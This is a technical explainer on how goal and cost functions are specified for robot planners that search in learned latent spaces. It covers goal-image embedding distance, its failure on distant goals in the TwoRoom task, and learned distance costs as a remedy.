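# Specifying goals and costs for planners that act in learned latent spaces

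## What a latent-space planner is and where the cost enters

A latent-space planner is a program that chooses actions by predicting where many candidate actions would lead and taking the ones whose predicted result scores best. Each prediction is a vector, a list of numbers that a neural network has learned to use as a summary of a camera image, and the latent space is the space of all such vectors. Researchers build these planners mainly for robots and test them on robot arms and in simulated mazes. The score is the planning cost, a single number for each candidate plan, where lower is better. This cost alone defines the planner's goal, so a badly written cost can make a competent planner pursue the wrong goal.

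The more common way to control a robot is to train a policy, a network that maps camera images directly to actions. In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) give the main argument against relying on one: a policy does no further reasoning once deployed, so its training must have included tasks similar to any it will be given. For a planner, engineers train only a model of how the world responds to actions. The planner then uses this model to search for suitable behaviour when someone sets a task.

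### From camera image to forecast

For example, a robot arm may have to push a block across a table onto a painted mark while a camera films the scene.

The encoder is the network that turns each camera image into a vector, called an embedding or latent state. The encoder in *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels to 192 numbers. DINO-WM keeps far more, a 14 by 14 grid of vectors, one for each patch of the image, with 384 numbers in each. None of these numbers is labelled "position of the block". Maes and colleagues trained a small separate network that recovers the block's location from the embedding almost perfectly, so the information is there, but the planner has no such readout. This is a large part of why the cost is hard to write. The natural instruction, "make the distance between block and mark small", depends on the positions of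 the block and the mark, which the planner does not have as explicit values.

The predictor is a second network that takes an embedding and an action and forecasts the next embedding. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained such a predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, for a real robot arm. Each action is seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its orientation and one for how far it opens or closes. Feeding the forecast back into the predictor with another action gives a forecast two steps ahead, and repeating this produces a chain of forecasts called a rollout. The encoder and predictor together form a latent world model. Models trained to predict embeddings rather than pixels are called joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs.

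A model that predicts embeddings can leave out unpredictable detail, such as the position of each blade of grass in a field (an example from Assran and colleagues), and it runs faster. They needed four minutes to plan a single robot action with Cosmos, a model that generates video. With V-JEPA 2-AC, which predicts embeddings, they needed 16 seconds on the same graphics card while trying ten times as many candidates.

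### One planning cycle

The settings below are those that Maes and colleagues used for a simulated pushing task close to the one at the table.

1. Encode. The encoder turns the current camera image into an embedding.
2. Sample. The planner draws 300 random action sequences from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution centred on zero. Each sequence has five steps, and each step bundles five basic movements. Most of the 300 would wave the arm about without touching the block.
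3. Roll out. For every sequence, the predictor chains its forecasts from the current embedding to the end of the five steps. The planner now has 300 imagined endings.
4. Score. The planning cost assigns a number to each ending. A sequence that leaves the block nearer the mark ought to come out cheaper than one that leaves it alone.
5. Refit. The planner keeps the 30 cheapest sequences, computes their mean and variance, and draws 300 new ones from a Gaussian with that mean and variance. If sweeping in from the right happened to nudge the block the right way, the second batch contains more sweeps from the right. After as many as 30 rounds of rolling out, scoring and refitting, the mean of the last distribution becomes the plan.
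6. Execute. The arm carries out the beginning of the plan.
7. Replan. The camera takes a new image, and the cycle starts again from wherever the block has actually ended up.

The sampling and refitting in steps 2 to 5 are the cross-entropy method (CEM). The outer loop is model-predictive control (MPC), in which the system plans a short way ahead, executes the start of the plan, observes the result and plans again. Control engineers have used MPC on industrial processes since the 1970s. Systems differ in how much of the plan they execute before replanning. Assran and colleagues execute one action, while Maes and colleagues execute the whole five-step plan.

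Replanning helps because forecasts are imperfect. Zhou and colleagues compared a planner that optimised once and executed the whole plan without feedback against one that replanned, using the same model and cost. Over 50 trials per task, replanning raised success from 80% to 98% in a maze and from 74% to 96% in a two-room navigation task, but only from 86% to 90%, or two more successful runs, in a pushing task.

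The search uses the goal only at step 4, but that step has a large influence. Each plan takes 30 rounds of 300 sequences, so the planner scores 9,000 endings, and every refit moves the search toward sequences with low cost.

The planner also plans only a short way ahead. According to Assran and colleagues, long plans are hard because errors accumulate as the predictor runs on its own output, and because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan. A planner that predicts five steps ahead in a fifty-step task will hardly ever find a finished job among its predicted outcomes, so it has to rank unfinished ones. For example, if the arm must swing round behind the block before it can push, the cost has to rate a state with the arm behind the unmoved block as better than one with the arm where it started. A cost that seems sensible for finished states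 may well fail to do so.

Planners can also use search methods other than CEM. Gradient descent starts from a single action sequence and adjusts the actions using derivatives of the cost, backpropagated through the predictor. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) samples action sequences as CEM does, but it updates the plan using all the samples, weighted by their exponentiated costs, instead of only an elite subset (*A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, 2026).

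The choice of search method can greatly affect success. Using the same model and cost, and without replanning, Zhou and colleagues got 86% success on their pushing task with CEM and 28% with gradient descent. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) compares four sampling searches on the same world models with the same number of model evaluations; on two-room navigation, the best and worst differed by 40 percentage points. A failed task is therefore weak evidence against a cost, since the search may have missed the lowest-cost plan.

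Results are hard to interpret even when the search method is fixed. *LeWAM* (2026) used CEM with two different world models. LeWorldModel did better than the other model at pushing (92.4% success against 84.0%) but much worse at moving a cube with a simulated arm (63.8% against 86.0%). A success rate always depends on the model, the search and the cost together, so the most useful experiments here vary only one of the three.

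### Training loss and planning cost

The training loss measures how accurately the predictor forecasts outcomes. The planner uses a separate but similar-looking number, the planning cost, to measure how desirable a forecast outcome is.

In LeWorldModel the main part of the training loss is

L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖²,

where ẑₜ₊₁ is the embedding that the predictor forecast and zₜ₊₁ is the embedding of the image that the camera in fact recorded next. Training adjusts the weights of the networks to make L small over a large set of recordings. Planning starts once those weights are fixed. The planner then looks for the actions a₁, …, a_H that minimise

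C(ẑ_H),

where H is the number of steps it looks ahead, ẑ_H is the forecast embedding at the end of the rollout and C is the planning cost. Training changes the model and leaves the recorded actions as they are; planning changes the actions and leaves the model as it is.

L and C are easy to confuse because C, like L, is very often a distance between embeddings, measured from ẑ_H to the embedding of a photograph of the goal. The arithmetic can be identical, but L compares a forecast with what happened, while C compares it with the desired outcome. If a predictor forecasts exactly how a block slides off the table, L is zero even if the block was supposed to stay on the table.

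A planner can fail because its model forecasts poorly even when its cost is adequate, and the reverse can also happen. Zhou and colleagues trained their model on different amounts of pushing data and planned with the same cost each time. The planner succeeded in 8% of trials when the model was trained on 200 recorded trajectories and in 92% when it was trained on 18,500, so the cost was adequate and the forecasts had caused the low success rate.

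In the extreme form of the opposite case, which researchers call collapse, the encoder maps every image to the same vector. The predictor can then forecast that vector without error, and L falls to zero. But the model is useless for planning, because every imagined ending is at distance zero from every goal and all plans tie. To prevent this, Maes and colleagues add a second term to their training loss that pushes the embeddings toward a spread-out Gaussian distribution. Assran and colleagues, like Zhou and colleagues, train the predictor on top of a fixed encoder that has already learned from other images or video.

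### A model without a goal

None of this training involves a task. Maes and colleagues use recordings of images and actions, without rewards or task descriptions. For V-JEPA 2-AC, Assran and colleagues used less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm controlled remotely by people. They included both failed and successful attempts, and left out any record of what the operators were trying to do or whether they succeeded.

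The resulting model contains no goal. Given an image of the block and a sweep of the arm, it predicts whether the block will go toward the mark or onto the floor, but it doesn't rank these outcomes. Ranking them requires a cost, which someone must supply. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with runs that start from the same image and differ only in the goal image. The planner behaves differently in each, with no retraining between runs.

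Other world models build a task into their training. TD-MPC2, which also plans in a latent space, uses reward signals to shape its embeddings. When Zhou and colleagues trained it on their own recordings without rewards, it failed every navigation, arm-reaching and pushing trial, which they attributed to poor embeddings in the absence of a reward. TD-MPC2 was designed to learn from rewards, so this harsh test is weak evidence of how well it performs when used as intended.

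A model without a goal can still reflect the goals behind its training data. The pushing data that Maes and colleagues use come from expert episodes, and their two-room data come from a script that heads first for the door and then for the target. The model's predictions are probably most reliable along routes like these. A new cost may favour outcomes that the demonstrators never came near, and the planner would then be scoring outcomes that the model has little basis for predicting. Both groups say their method works only if the recordings cover the environment broadly.

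In LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC, a person supplies the goal for each task. Yann LeCun, a co-author of all three, has proposed building a more permanent cost into the agent. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes this cost as having two parts, neither of which is in the three planners. The intrinsic cost scores immediate discomfort and stays fixed during training, and a learned critic predicts its future values.

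### The test tasks

A handful of tasks recur in this research, all of them simulated except the last.

- TwoRoom: a dot has to travel from one room to a target in the next, through the only door in the wall between them. Zhou and colleagues call their version Wall.
- PointMaze: a ball that moves under applied forces, and so has momentum, has to reach a target in a maze.
- AntMaze: a four-legged robot takes the place of the ball, so the planner has to manage walking as well as the route.
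- Push-T: a small round pusher has to shove a T-shaped block into a given position and angle.
- Franka arm: a real seven-jointed arm with a two-finger gripper has to reach for, grasp or move objects on a table, with one ordinary camera for sight.

TwoRoom is visually the simplest of these and one of the more useful for studying costs. A dot next to the wall may be a few centimetres from its target in a straight line but much farther away through the door, so a cost that measures only closeness can reward the wrong move.

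The high success rates on these tasks are mostly for nearby goals. In their TwoRoom tests, Maes and colleagues pick a starting state from a recorded episode, use the state 25 time steps later as the goal, and allow 50 steps to reach it. Zhou and colleagues choose Push-T targets that the pusher can reach within 25 steps. Choosing goals this way guarantees that a solution exists and keeps the goal within about one planning horizon of the start, where the cost has to account for the least remaining work.

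## Setting a goal with an image

The usual way to give a latent-space planner a goal is with a photograph of the finished task. For the block on the table, instead of defining "on the mark" in terms of positions, someone sets the block on the painted mark by hand, takes a picture with the robot's own camera and puts the block back. The encoder turns the picture into an embedding, z_g, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted outcome has an embedding close to z_g.

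### The embedding-distance cost

DINO-WM and LeWorldModel measure closeness by the squared L2 distance,

C = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖₂²,

where ẑ_H is again the embedding that the predictor forecasts for the end of the rollout. To compute C, the planner subtracts one embedding from the other number by number, squares each difference and adds up the squares. V-JEPA 2-AC uses the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences without squaring them. Assran and colleagues call their cost an energy and write it as

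E(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s_k, z_k) − z_g‖₁.

Here z_k is the embedding of the current camera image, s_k is the measured position, orientation and opening of the gripper, and P(…) is the predicted embedding after the T actions.

Either cost is zero only when the forecast matches the goal embedding in every component. A positive cost measures the total mismatch but doesn't show what is wrong. A block beside its mark raises the cost, and so does an arm in the wrong corner of the image. In the Push-T task of Zhou and colleagues, the goal image shows both the pusher and the block, and a run succeeds only if both end up where the image shows them. Someone who cares only about the block can't express that with a single image, and even a mug in the background counts toward the distance.

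### Variants of the cost

The planner can measure the distance between a predicted ending and the goal with L1 or squared L2, and the choice can change which plan it picks. Suppose one predicted ending differs from the goal by 3 in a single number, and another differs by 1 in each of three numbers. The L1 distance is 3 for both. The squared L2 distance is 9 for the first and 3 for the second, so the planner picks the second. Squaring makes large mismatches count for more relative to small ones, so the planner tends to avoid endings with one large mismatch. Each group plans with the same kind of distance it used to train its predictor. It is hard to tell from these systems which distance gives better plans, because they also differ in encoder, predictor and tasks.

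An encoder can represent an image as a grid of vectors, one per patch, or as a single vector. With a grid, the cost compares each patch of the predicted scene with the patch at the same place in the goal image. The cost then depends directly on where objects are, so the goal image has to be taken from the same viewpoint as the predicted scene. With a single vector, the cost can reflect all the objects' positions only if the encoder has stored them in that vector.

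Zhou and colleagues tested the difference with DINOv2, the pretrained image network that serves as their encoder. It produces both a grid of patch vectors and a single summary vector for the whole image. With the grid, the planner succeeded in 90% of Push-T trials, 96% of trials in the two-room task and 92% of trials in Reacher, where a simulated two-jointed arm must reach a given pose. With the summary vector, it succeeded in 44%, 58% and 60%. The choice hardly mattered in PointMaze (98% against 96%). They attribute the lower success rates to the summary vector dropping spatial detail that manipulation needs. However, the experiment can't show how much of the drop comes from the cost function, because the predictor also had to forecast from the poorer embedding.

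A single vector can be enough if the encoder has learned from recordings of the task itself. LeWorldModel has such an encoder, and Maes and colleagues report 96% on Push-T with its 192 numbers per image, against 92% for DINO-WM with 75,264. Because its vector is short, LeWorldModel also finishes a plan in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM in their measurements. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a factor of about 75 with its own implementation and largest search budget. A faster planner can search more widely in the same time, and when Maes and colleagues gave both planners the same amount of computation, LeWorldModel did clearly better on Push-T and on a simulated cube-moving task.

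**The last prediction or the whole rollout.** All three planners score only the end of the rollout. A planner could instead add up the distances along the way,

C = Σₜ wₜ ‖ẑₜ − z_g‖₂²,

with weights wₜ that set how much each step counts. Scoring only the end leaves the route free. If the arm has to swing away from its final position to get behind the block, the detour costs nothing so long as the rollout ends well, whereas the sum charges for every step of it. The sum has an advantage in timing. When only the end counts, a plan that arrives at step five is as cheap as one that arrives at step two and waits, so a planner that replans after every action has no incentive to hurry. A sum favours early arrival, and larger weights on early steps would put more trust in the forecasts with the least accumulated error.

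In one of the two laboratories where Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC, there was no need to choose which prediction to compare with the goal, because the planner planned only one action ahead and so each candidate action had only one prediction. Such a planner always picks the action whose predicted result is closest to the goal image, so it can only solve tasks in which each useful action immediately reduces that distance.

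The cost can include the arm's measured pose or leave it out. A robot's joint sensors give the position of its gripper far more exactly than a camera does. V-JEPA 2-AC feeds this measurement to the predictor, as s_k in the formula above, but leaves it out of the cost. Where such a measurement is available, Zhou and colleagues append it to the patch vectors, which makes it part of the latent state, although they describe the goal as an image alone. Scoring the pose requires a numerical target, which a photograph doesn't provide. If the pose also had much weight in the cost, an empty gripper in the right place would score well even if the cup it should be holding were still on the other side of the table.

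Planning can work well without the pose. On Push-T, LeWorldModel used only images and outperformed DINO-WM, which also used the pose. The same choice arises for other sensors, such as touch. *ContactWorld* (2026) studies robots that use both touch and vision, and includes a planner that gives touch readings to the predictor but scores only the predicted visual embedding in the cost. Comparing this planner with one that scores both touch and vision separates the value of touch for prediction from its effect on the cost, which otherwise change together.

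### Results in simulation

Zhou and colleagues ran the world model DreamerV3 on the same four tasks as DINO-WM. It solved every trial in PointMaze and the two-room task, but only 64% in Reacher and 30% on Push-T, compared with DINO-WM's 92% and 90%. The comparison favours DINO-WM because DreamerV3, like TD-MPC2, had to learn without the rewards it normally uses. The results still suggest that the goal-image cost can guide pushing, where small errors in contact ruin a plan.

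In two other DINO-WM tasks, a simulated arm rearranges a rope and sweeps about a hundred loose particles into a square. The results are scored by Chamfer distance, which adds up how far each point of the result lies from the nearest point of the target, and vice versa. DINO-WM scored 0.41 on the rope and 0.26 on the particles, against 1.11 and 0.37 for IRIS, the next best model. Each figure comes from ten trials. Images suit goals like these especially well, because the shape of a rope is easy to show but tedious to specify in coordinates.

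Results were weaker when the scene itself was new. DINO-WM still succeeded in 82% of trials when walls and doors were in places not included in the training recordings, but success fell to 34% with new block shapes. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to prediction error, because the model has difficulty inferring how an unfamiliar shape responds to a push. A new goal image needs no retraining, but the model must still be able to predict how the objects in it behave.

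Maes and colleagues compared LeWorldModel with DINO-WM and PLDM (planning with latent dynamics models), an earlier planner by Vlad Sobal and colleagues. Like LeWorldModel, PLDM learns its encoder and predictor together from images, but its training loss has seven terms that are hard to balance. It succeeded in 78% of Push-T trials, averaged over three training runs, well behind the other two. Maes and colleagues tried 256 settings of PLDM's loss on Push-T and used the best one for every task, whereas PLDM's developers tuned it separately for each environment. The reported results may therefore understate PLDM's performance on other tasks.

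The ranking was different in other tasks. LeWorldModel led in Reacher, DINO-WM was slightly ahead at moving the cube, and both DINO-WM and PLDM beat LeWorldModel in TwoRoom, the simplest task. A small readout network could recover the dot's position from LeWorldModel's embedding as accurately as from PLDM's. Maes and colleagues conclude that the embedding contains the needed information and that the failure has another cause, such as the predictor or the planning procedure. They also suspect that their training loss, which spreads the embeddings over 192 dimensions, produces a less orderly latent space when only two coordinates of the scene vary. If so, a readout can recover the position even though the plain distance between embeddings reflects it poorly.

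All these goals were close to the start, and embedding distance becomes much less reliable for distant goals. LeWorldModel's goal images were also ideal, because they came from the same simulated camera as the start image and differed from it only in what the task had moved.

### V-JEPA 2-AC on real robot arms

Assran and colleagues tested the cost under harder conditions. They trained their encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They trained the predictor, which has about 300 million weights, on 62 hours of unlabelled video from Droid, a collection of recordings of Franka arms. The Droid clips were four seconds long, at four frames a second. The training loss included the usual one-step prediction and a two-step rollout, so that the predictor would learn to predict from its own output.

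They then ran the model on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in Droid. Both arms used the same weights and a single uncalibrated, low-resolution colour camera each, and the team collected no training data from either robot. The planner could move the gripper at most about 13 cm per action, since larger movements were rare in the training data.

The easiest test was to move the gripper to the position shown in a goal picture. In three such tasks, the gripper came within 4 cm of its target, getting closer with every action. For one task, the team also plotted the cost of many possible first movements in the horizontal plane. The resulting surface was smooth, and bowl-shaped near its minimum, which makes a search easier. The minimum was in the right direction but at about 5 cm along one axis instead of the correct 10 cm, an error that replanning can compensate for.

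LeWorldModel's results on Push-T suggest that the cost surface may be harder to optimize over when objects are involved, a possibility that one slice through one reaching task can't rule out. With the same model and cost, plain gradient descent found a successful plan in 26% of trials, compared with 84% for Adam (a more elaborate gradient method) and 96% for the cross-entropy method.

The success rates below are from the tests with objects. Each laboratory ran ten trials per entry. The comparison policy, Octo, had learned from over a million robot recordings, and Assran and colleagues trained it further on all of Droid. It also takes images as goals.

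| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, laboratory 1 | V-JEPA 2-AC, laboratory 2 | Octo, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 70% | 60% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| Reach while holding a cup | 90% | 60% | 15% |
| Reach while holding a box | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Pick and place a cup | 80% | 80% | 15% |
| Pick and place a box | 80% | 50% | 10% |

Small errors make a grasp fail. To pick up the cup, the gripper has to put one finger inside and close on the rim, and a slightly misplaced movement misses it. The gripper can grasp the box in more ways, but it has to open its fingers wide enough first. A correct grasp may look almost the same as a near miss in the camera image, in which case the cost differs little between them.

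In the table, V-JEPA 2-AC picked and placed the box in 13 of 20 trials but grasped it in only 5 of 20, even though picking and placing an object includes grasping it. Chance could explain some difference over 20 trials, but a gap this large more likely means that the tasks differed in their starting positions or in what counted as success. The rates are therefore not a reliable measure of which skill is harder.

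The pick-and-place rates also depend on two subgoal images that Assran and colleagues gave the planner for this task but not for the others. The first showed the gripper holding the object at its starting position, and the second showed the object near its destination. The planner worked toward the first subgoal for 4 steps, the second for the next 10 and the image of the final outcome for the last 4, switching on this fixed schedule whether or not it had reached the subgoal.

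A person had already worked out that the robot must grasp before it carries, and roughly how long each part takes. The success rates therefore measure how well the planner solves three short problems in a row. Assran and colleagues say that pick-and-place without subgoal images would require planning over a longer horizon. Given only the final image, a planner that looks one action ahead would probably leave the cup behind and move the empty gripper straight to the destination, because that immediately makes the scene look more like the goal. Hierarchical planners can work from a single goal image because they generate the intermediate targets themselves.

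The team also built the same kind of cost in the latent space of Cosmos, the video-generating model. With it, the arm in the second laboratory reached its target in 80% of trials but never completed a pick-and-place task. The comparison is uneven because searching with Cosmos was much slower, so the planner tried only a tenth as many candidates.

### What a goal image saves and what it requires

The main benefit of a goal image is that a new task needs only a new picture. Nobody has to write a reward function, and the robots in the two laboratories never practised the tasks. Zhou and colleagues contrast this with other methods that plan from recorded data, which need expert demonstrations, labelled key points on objects, a detailed reward or a separate pretrained model that infers actions. They also argue that an image can specify a goal, such as the exact angle of a T-shaped block, more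 precisely than a text prompt can.

An image goal requires someone to supply a picture of an outcome that does not exist yet. This is easy in a simulator, because the experimenter can copy a frame from a recording or place the objects by command. On a real table, it usually means doing the job once by hand. That is worthwhile if the robot will repeat the job many times, but it defeats the purpose if the job comes up only once. Pick-and-place requires three pictures, and one of them shows the gripper around the cup, so someone must first steer the arm there. Assran and colleagues list the reliance on image goals as a limitation of their method and expect that people who use robots outside the laboratory will often find language more natural.

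A goal image may also contain information the robot could not yet have. *EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) lists this as a limitation of its own planner, which is built for goals that start out of sight. In one test, a robot in a simulated kitchen has to drive to the fridge. A planner based on LeWorldModel succeeded in 10 of 22 trials when the robot could see nearly the whole fridge from the start, and in none of 6 when less than half was visible. If the forecasts do not contain the fridge, they are all about equally far from the goal image, so the cost does little to guide the search.

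Their remedy keeps the embedding distance and subtracts a bonus for exploring. The predictor produces ten forecasts for the same actions, and the planner adds up their squared distances to the goal, then subtracts an amount proportional to how much the forecasts differ. This lowers the cost of actions that lead toward unseen parts of the kitchen. In trials with the fridge mostly hidden, the bonus raised success from 1 in 6 to 5 in 6. With the fridge in plain view, it lowered success slightly, from 21 to 19 in 22. Six trials are very few, but the small loss makes sense because part of the cost now rewards uncertainty, which doesn't help once the robot can see its goal.

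V-JEPA 2-AC is also sensitive to camera position. The predictor receives movements along the axes of the robot's base and has to infer from the image which way those axes point. Often the base is out of view, and the image then doesn't determine their direction. Assran and colleagues tried camera positions by hand until they found one that worked well in all their experiments. The arms succeeded in laboratories that were new to the model, but with this hand-picked camera position.

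## Checking whether embedding distance measures progress

Embedding distance is a useful planning cost only if states whose embeddings are closer to the goal's embedding are also closer to finishing the task. Researchers can check this on existing recordings before they do any planning.

### The pair test and the ranking test

The simpler check takes pairs of recorded states and compares the distance between their embeddings with the true distance, which can be a length in space or the number of steps needed to get from one state to the other. Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, is 1 if embedding distance rises linearly with true distance and 0 if there is no linear trend. Spearman's coefficient compares only the rank order, which suits CEM better because CEM keeps the lowest-cost sequences regardless of how much lower their costs are. Computing the correlation separately for near and far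 pairs also helps, since a distance that is accurate nearby and useless far away can still have a fairly high overall r.

A ranking test checks the predictor as well as the encoder, whereas the pair test checks only the encoder. The experimenter ranks a batch of candidate action sequences from one starting state by their planning cost, runs each sequence in a simulator, and compares the ranking with the true distance left to the goal at the end of each run. If a good sequence in the batch is ranked poorly, the search did not cause that error.

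### A wall with a door

TwoRoom shows why the choice of "true distance" matters. Suppose the dot is 10 units to the left of the wall, the goal is 10 units to the right of it at the same height, and the only door is 60 units further up. The straight-line distance is 20 units, but the route through the door is about 122 units long. Along that route, the straight-line distance to the goal has to rise to about 61 units at the door, roughly triple its starting value, before it can fall to zero.

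A rollout long enough to reach the goal would avoid the problem, but LeWorldModel's 25-step rollout is too short. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) reports that the dot typically moves 13.3 units in five steps in the recordings. At that speed, the rollout covers about 67 units and ends just past the door, some 55 units from the goal. If the cost measures straight-line distance, this ending scores worse than staying put, and pressing against the wall scores best. Replanning doesn't help, because the planner then starts from the wall and has the same choice.

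For planning, the true distance should be the length of the open route to the goal or the number of steps needed to reach it. A cost can therefore fail even if it measures position perfectly.

### Singh's measurements in TwoRoom

Singh built an independent version of LeWorldModel and trained it on TwoRoom. With the usual embedding-distance cost, it reached 94% of goals 25 frames ahead within 50 steps, but only 26% of goals 100 frames ahead, even with 150 steps. The weights released by Maes and colleagues showed a similar drop, from 84% to 14%. The distant goals also come only from episodes in which the data-collection script ran out of time, because recorded episodes have at most 101 frames and a goal 100 frames ahead needs all of them. Each of these episodes allows only one starting point.

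To explain the drop, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) ran the pair test on 7,140 pairs of positions and found an overall correlation of r = 0.426. The results by distance were as follows:

| True distance (arena units) | Mean embedding distance | r within the band |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.92 | 0.668 |
| 20–40 | 18.52 | 0.182 |
| 40–60 | 19.68 | 0.115 |
| 60–80 | 20.04 | 0.104 |
| 80–100 | 20.61 | 0.122 |
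| 100–120 | 20.68 | −0.029 |
| 120–150 | 20.60 | falling |
| 150–300 | 19.93 | falling |

The embedding distance rises mostly within the first 20 units. It is nearly flat from about 80 units and falls by about 4% beyond about 120. Because the fall is so small, I would put more weight on the flatness, which leaves a planner 200 units from its goal with almost no signal about which way to go.

The planning failures fit this pattern. Singh's model reached every goal less than 60 units from the dot's starting position, 37% of those between 60 and 100 units away, and 6% of those between 100 and 140. In 26 of the 37 failures, the dot finished farther from the goal than it had started.

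The embedding nevertheless contains the dot's position, as Maes and colleagues had found. Singh fitted a linear probe, which computes each coordinate as a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, on 350 positions and tested it on 150 others. The probe explained 99% of the variation (R² = 0.992), with a mean error of 1.72 units. Distances between the decoded positions correlated with true distances at 0.99.

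Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics*, found that embedding distance can fail to reflect information that the embedding contains. The directions of LeWorldModel's embedding that encode position contribute less than 1% of the squared distance. When they computed the cost from those directions alone, success on a set of TwoRoom goals rose from 1.7% to 90.8%. With only the remaining directions, it stayed at 1.7%. This supports Maes and colleagues' suspicion that spreading embeddings over 192 dimensions works badly for a two-coordinate scene.

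They also ran the ranking test, with 300 candidate sequences per start. The embedding-distance cost had almost no correlation (0.018) with the true remaining route. On average, it ranked almost a third of the other candidates ahead of the best one.

### Changing only the cost

Singh then tried two other costs, leaving the encoder, predictor and search unchanged. One decodes positions with the linear probe and measures the distance between them. The other is a small network that takes two embeddings and estimates how many frames apart they are. Singh trained it on pairs of frames from the same recorded episode, without position labels. The next section covers learned costs.

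Singh tested each combination on 50 episodes, using the same episodes for every cost.

| Model weights and goal | Embedding distance | Decoded position | Learned frame count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's, 25 frames ahead | 94% | 92% | 98% |
| Singh's, 100 frames ahead | 26% | 88% | 98% |
| Original, 100 frames ahead | 14% | 70% | 34% |

With Singh's weights and the learned cost, the planner reached distant goals as often as near ones. It reached 92% of the distant goals even when Singh cut the step limit from 150 to 50, so the gain did not come from extra time.

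The learned cost beat decoded position here even though it predicts distance in space less accurately (r = 0.819 against 0.990). This is probably because the learned cost accounts for the wall. Singh compared pairs of states with the same straight-line separation and found that the learned cost was on average 24% higher when the wall lay between them. Squared embedding distance was 4% lower for such pairs, and decoded position can't reflect the wall.

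On the original weights the order reversed, with the learned cost reaching 34% and the linear one 70%. Singh's explanation is that the network had learned from embeddings of real images, but the planner applied it to predicted ones. The network's average error rose from 10.4 frames on real embeddings to 18.0 on predicted ones with the original weights, but hardly changed with Singh's own weights, which predicted more accurately. A linear readout is less likely to produce extreme values on unfamiliar inputs.

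This explanation is incomplete, because the 34% comes from a version that Singh had already retrained to also handle predicted embeddings. Retraining cut the extra error on predictions from 74% to 11%, yet the linear cost still did twice as well. This may be because the retraining used predictions for recorded actions, while CEM also scores many random action sequences, for which the predictions may be much worse.

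The study covers one simple environment, and Singh trained each model with a single random seed. Singh compared four sets of weights and found that success on distant goals rose with the rank correlation between embedding distance and true distance, from 14% at a correlation of 0.42 to 80% at 0.87. But the two better models also used different action inputs and a shorter image history, so the comparison can't show why their embedding distances tracked true distance better.

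Singh's result needed replication, and Li, Wang and colleagues provide it. They compared embedding distance with a similar learned cost on 100 long-distance TwoRoom episodes, using three separately trained copies of LeWorldModel. The learned cost raised average success from 7.0% to 96.7%. With PLDM, it raised average success from 32.7% to 84.0%. The planner never succeeded when the cost was trained on shuffled labels, so adding an arbitrary network does not produce the gain.

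### Prediction error as a rival explanation

Researchers usually suspect the predictor when a planner fails on distant goals, because prediction errors accumulate over a rollout. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives an error bound for planners that sum predicted rewards along a rollout. In that bound, the total error can grow with the square of the planning horizon, even when the one-step error is small. If each step adds an error of ε, the forecast at step t is off by tε, and the errors over H steps sum to about εH²/2. A cost that scores only the last forecast avoids this sum, but it still depends on the forecast with the most accumulated error.

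The two explanations can both be true. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, give an inequality that separates them. Let C(ẑ_H) be the cost of the predicted ending, C(z_H) the cost computed from an image of the real ending after the same actions, and D the squared true distance to the goal. Then

|C(ẑ_H) − D| ≤ |C(ẑ_H) − C(z_H)| + |C(z_H) − D|.

The left side is the total error in the planner's score. The first term on the right is rollout error, which is zero if the forecast is perfect. The second is the distortion of the distance, which a perfect forecast does not remove.

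If no embedding is longer than R, the rollout error in a squared L2 cost is at most 4R times the forecast error ‖ẑ_H − z_H‖. The distortion is bounded if embedding distance is always between k₁ and k₂ times the true distance. C(z_H) is then between k₁²D and k₂²D, so the cost is trustworthy only if k₁ and k₂ are close together. Singh's table shows that they are far apart in TwoRoom. Embedding distance per arena unit averages at least 0.8 for pairs less than 20 units apart and at most 0.13 for pairs more than 150 units apart, a difference of about a factor of six.

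The inequality is a limited diagnostic because it gives only an upper bound, and the two errors can partly cancel. Doubling the cost changes its gap from D but not the planner's choice, so a ranking test better reflects the cost's effect on planning. The inequality also does not account for the planner's search.

In TwoRoom, the evidence suggests that planning failed mainly because of the distance used as the cost. Singh rolled the predictor forward on recorded actions and compared its error with the error of assuming that nothing moves. The ratio was 0.09 after 25 steps, the length of the planner's rollout, and 0.19 after 75. Changing the cost gave stronger evidence, since it raised the share of distant goals reached from 26% to 98% with the same predictor. Models with more accurate one-step forecasts also did not plan better over long distances. Among the models for which Singh reports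 both figures, the one with the worst forecasts (an error of 0.829 relative to assuming no movement) did best with the ordinary cost, reaching 80% of distant goals, while the most accurate one (0.116) reached 26%. *ATM* (2026) likewise found across three tasks that prediction loss was a poor guide to planning performance, and that how well the action can be inferred from the embeddings before and after it was a better one.

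Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive but Not Plannable*, trained LeWorldModel both to forecast several steps ahead and to recognise which states could be reached within a given number of steps. Success on the Wall task rose from 52.8% to 83.6%. Because the training targeted rollout error and distorted distance together, the gain can't be credited to either one alone.

The search is a third possible cause of failure. In *IMWM* (2026), a planner with perfect forecasts barely outperformed one with a learned model when both used the same cost and search budget. The paper attributes this to the search, but a faulty cost would produce the same result. Li, Wang and colleagues enlarged the search in TwoRoom from 300 to 1,000 sequences per round and doubled the number of rounds, but the success rate with embedding distance was still only 2.5%.

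### How far ahead embedding distance guides a robot arm

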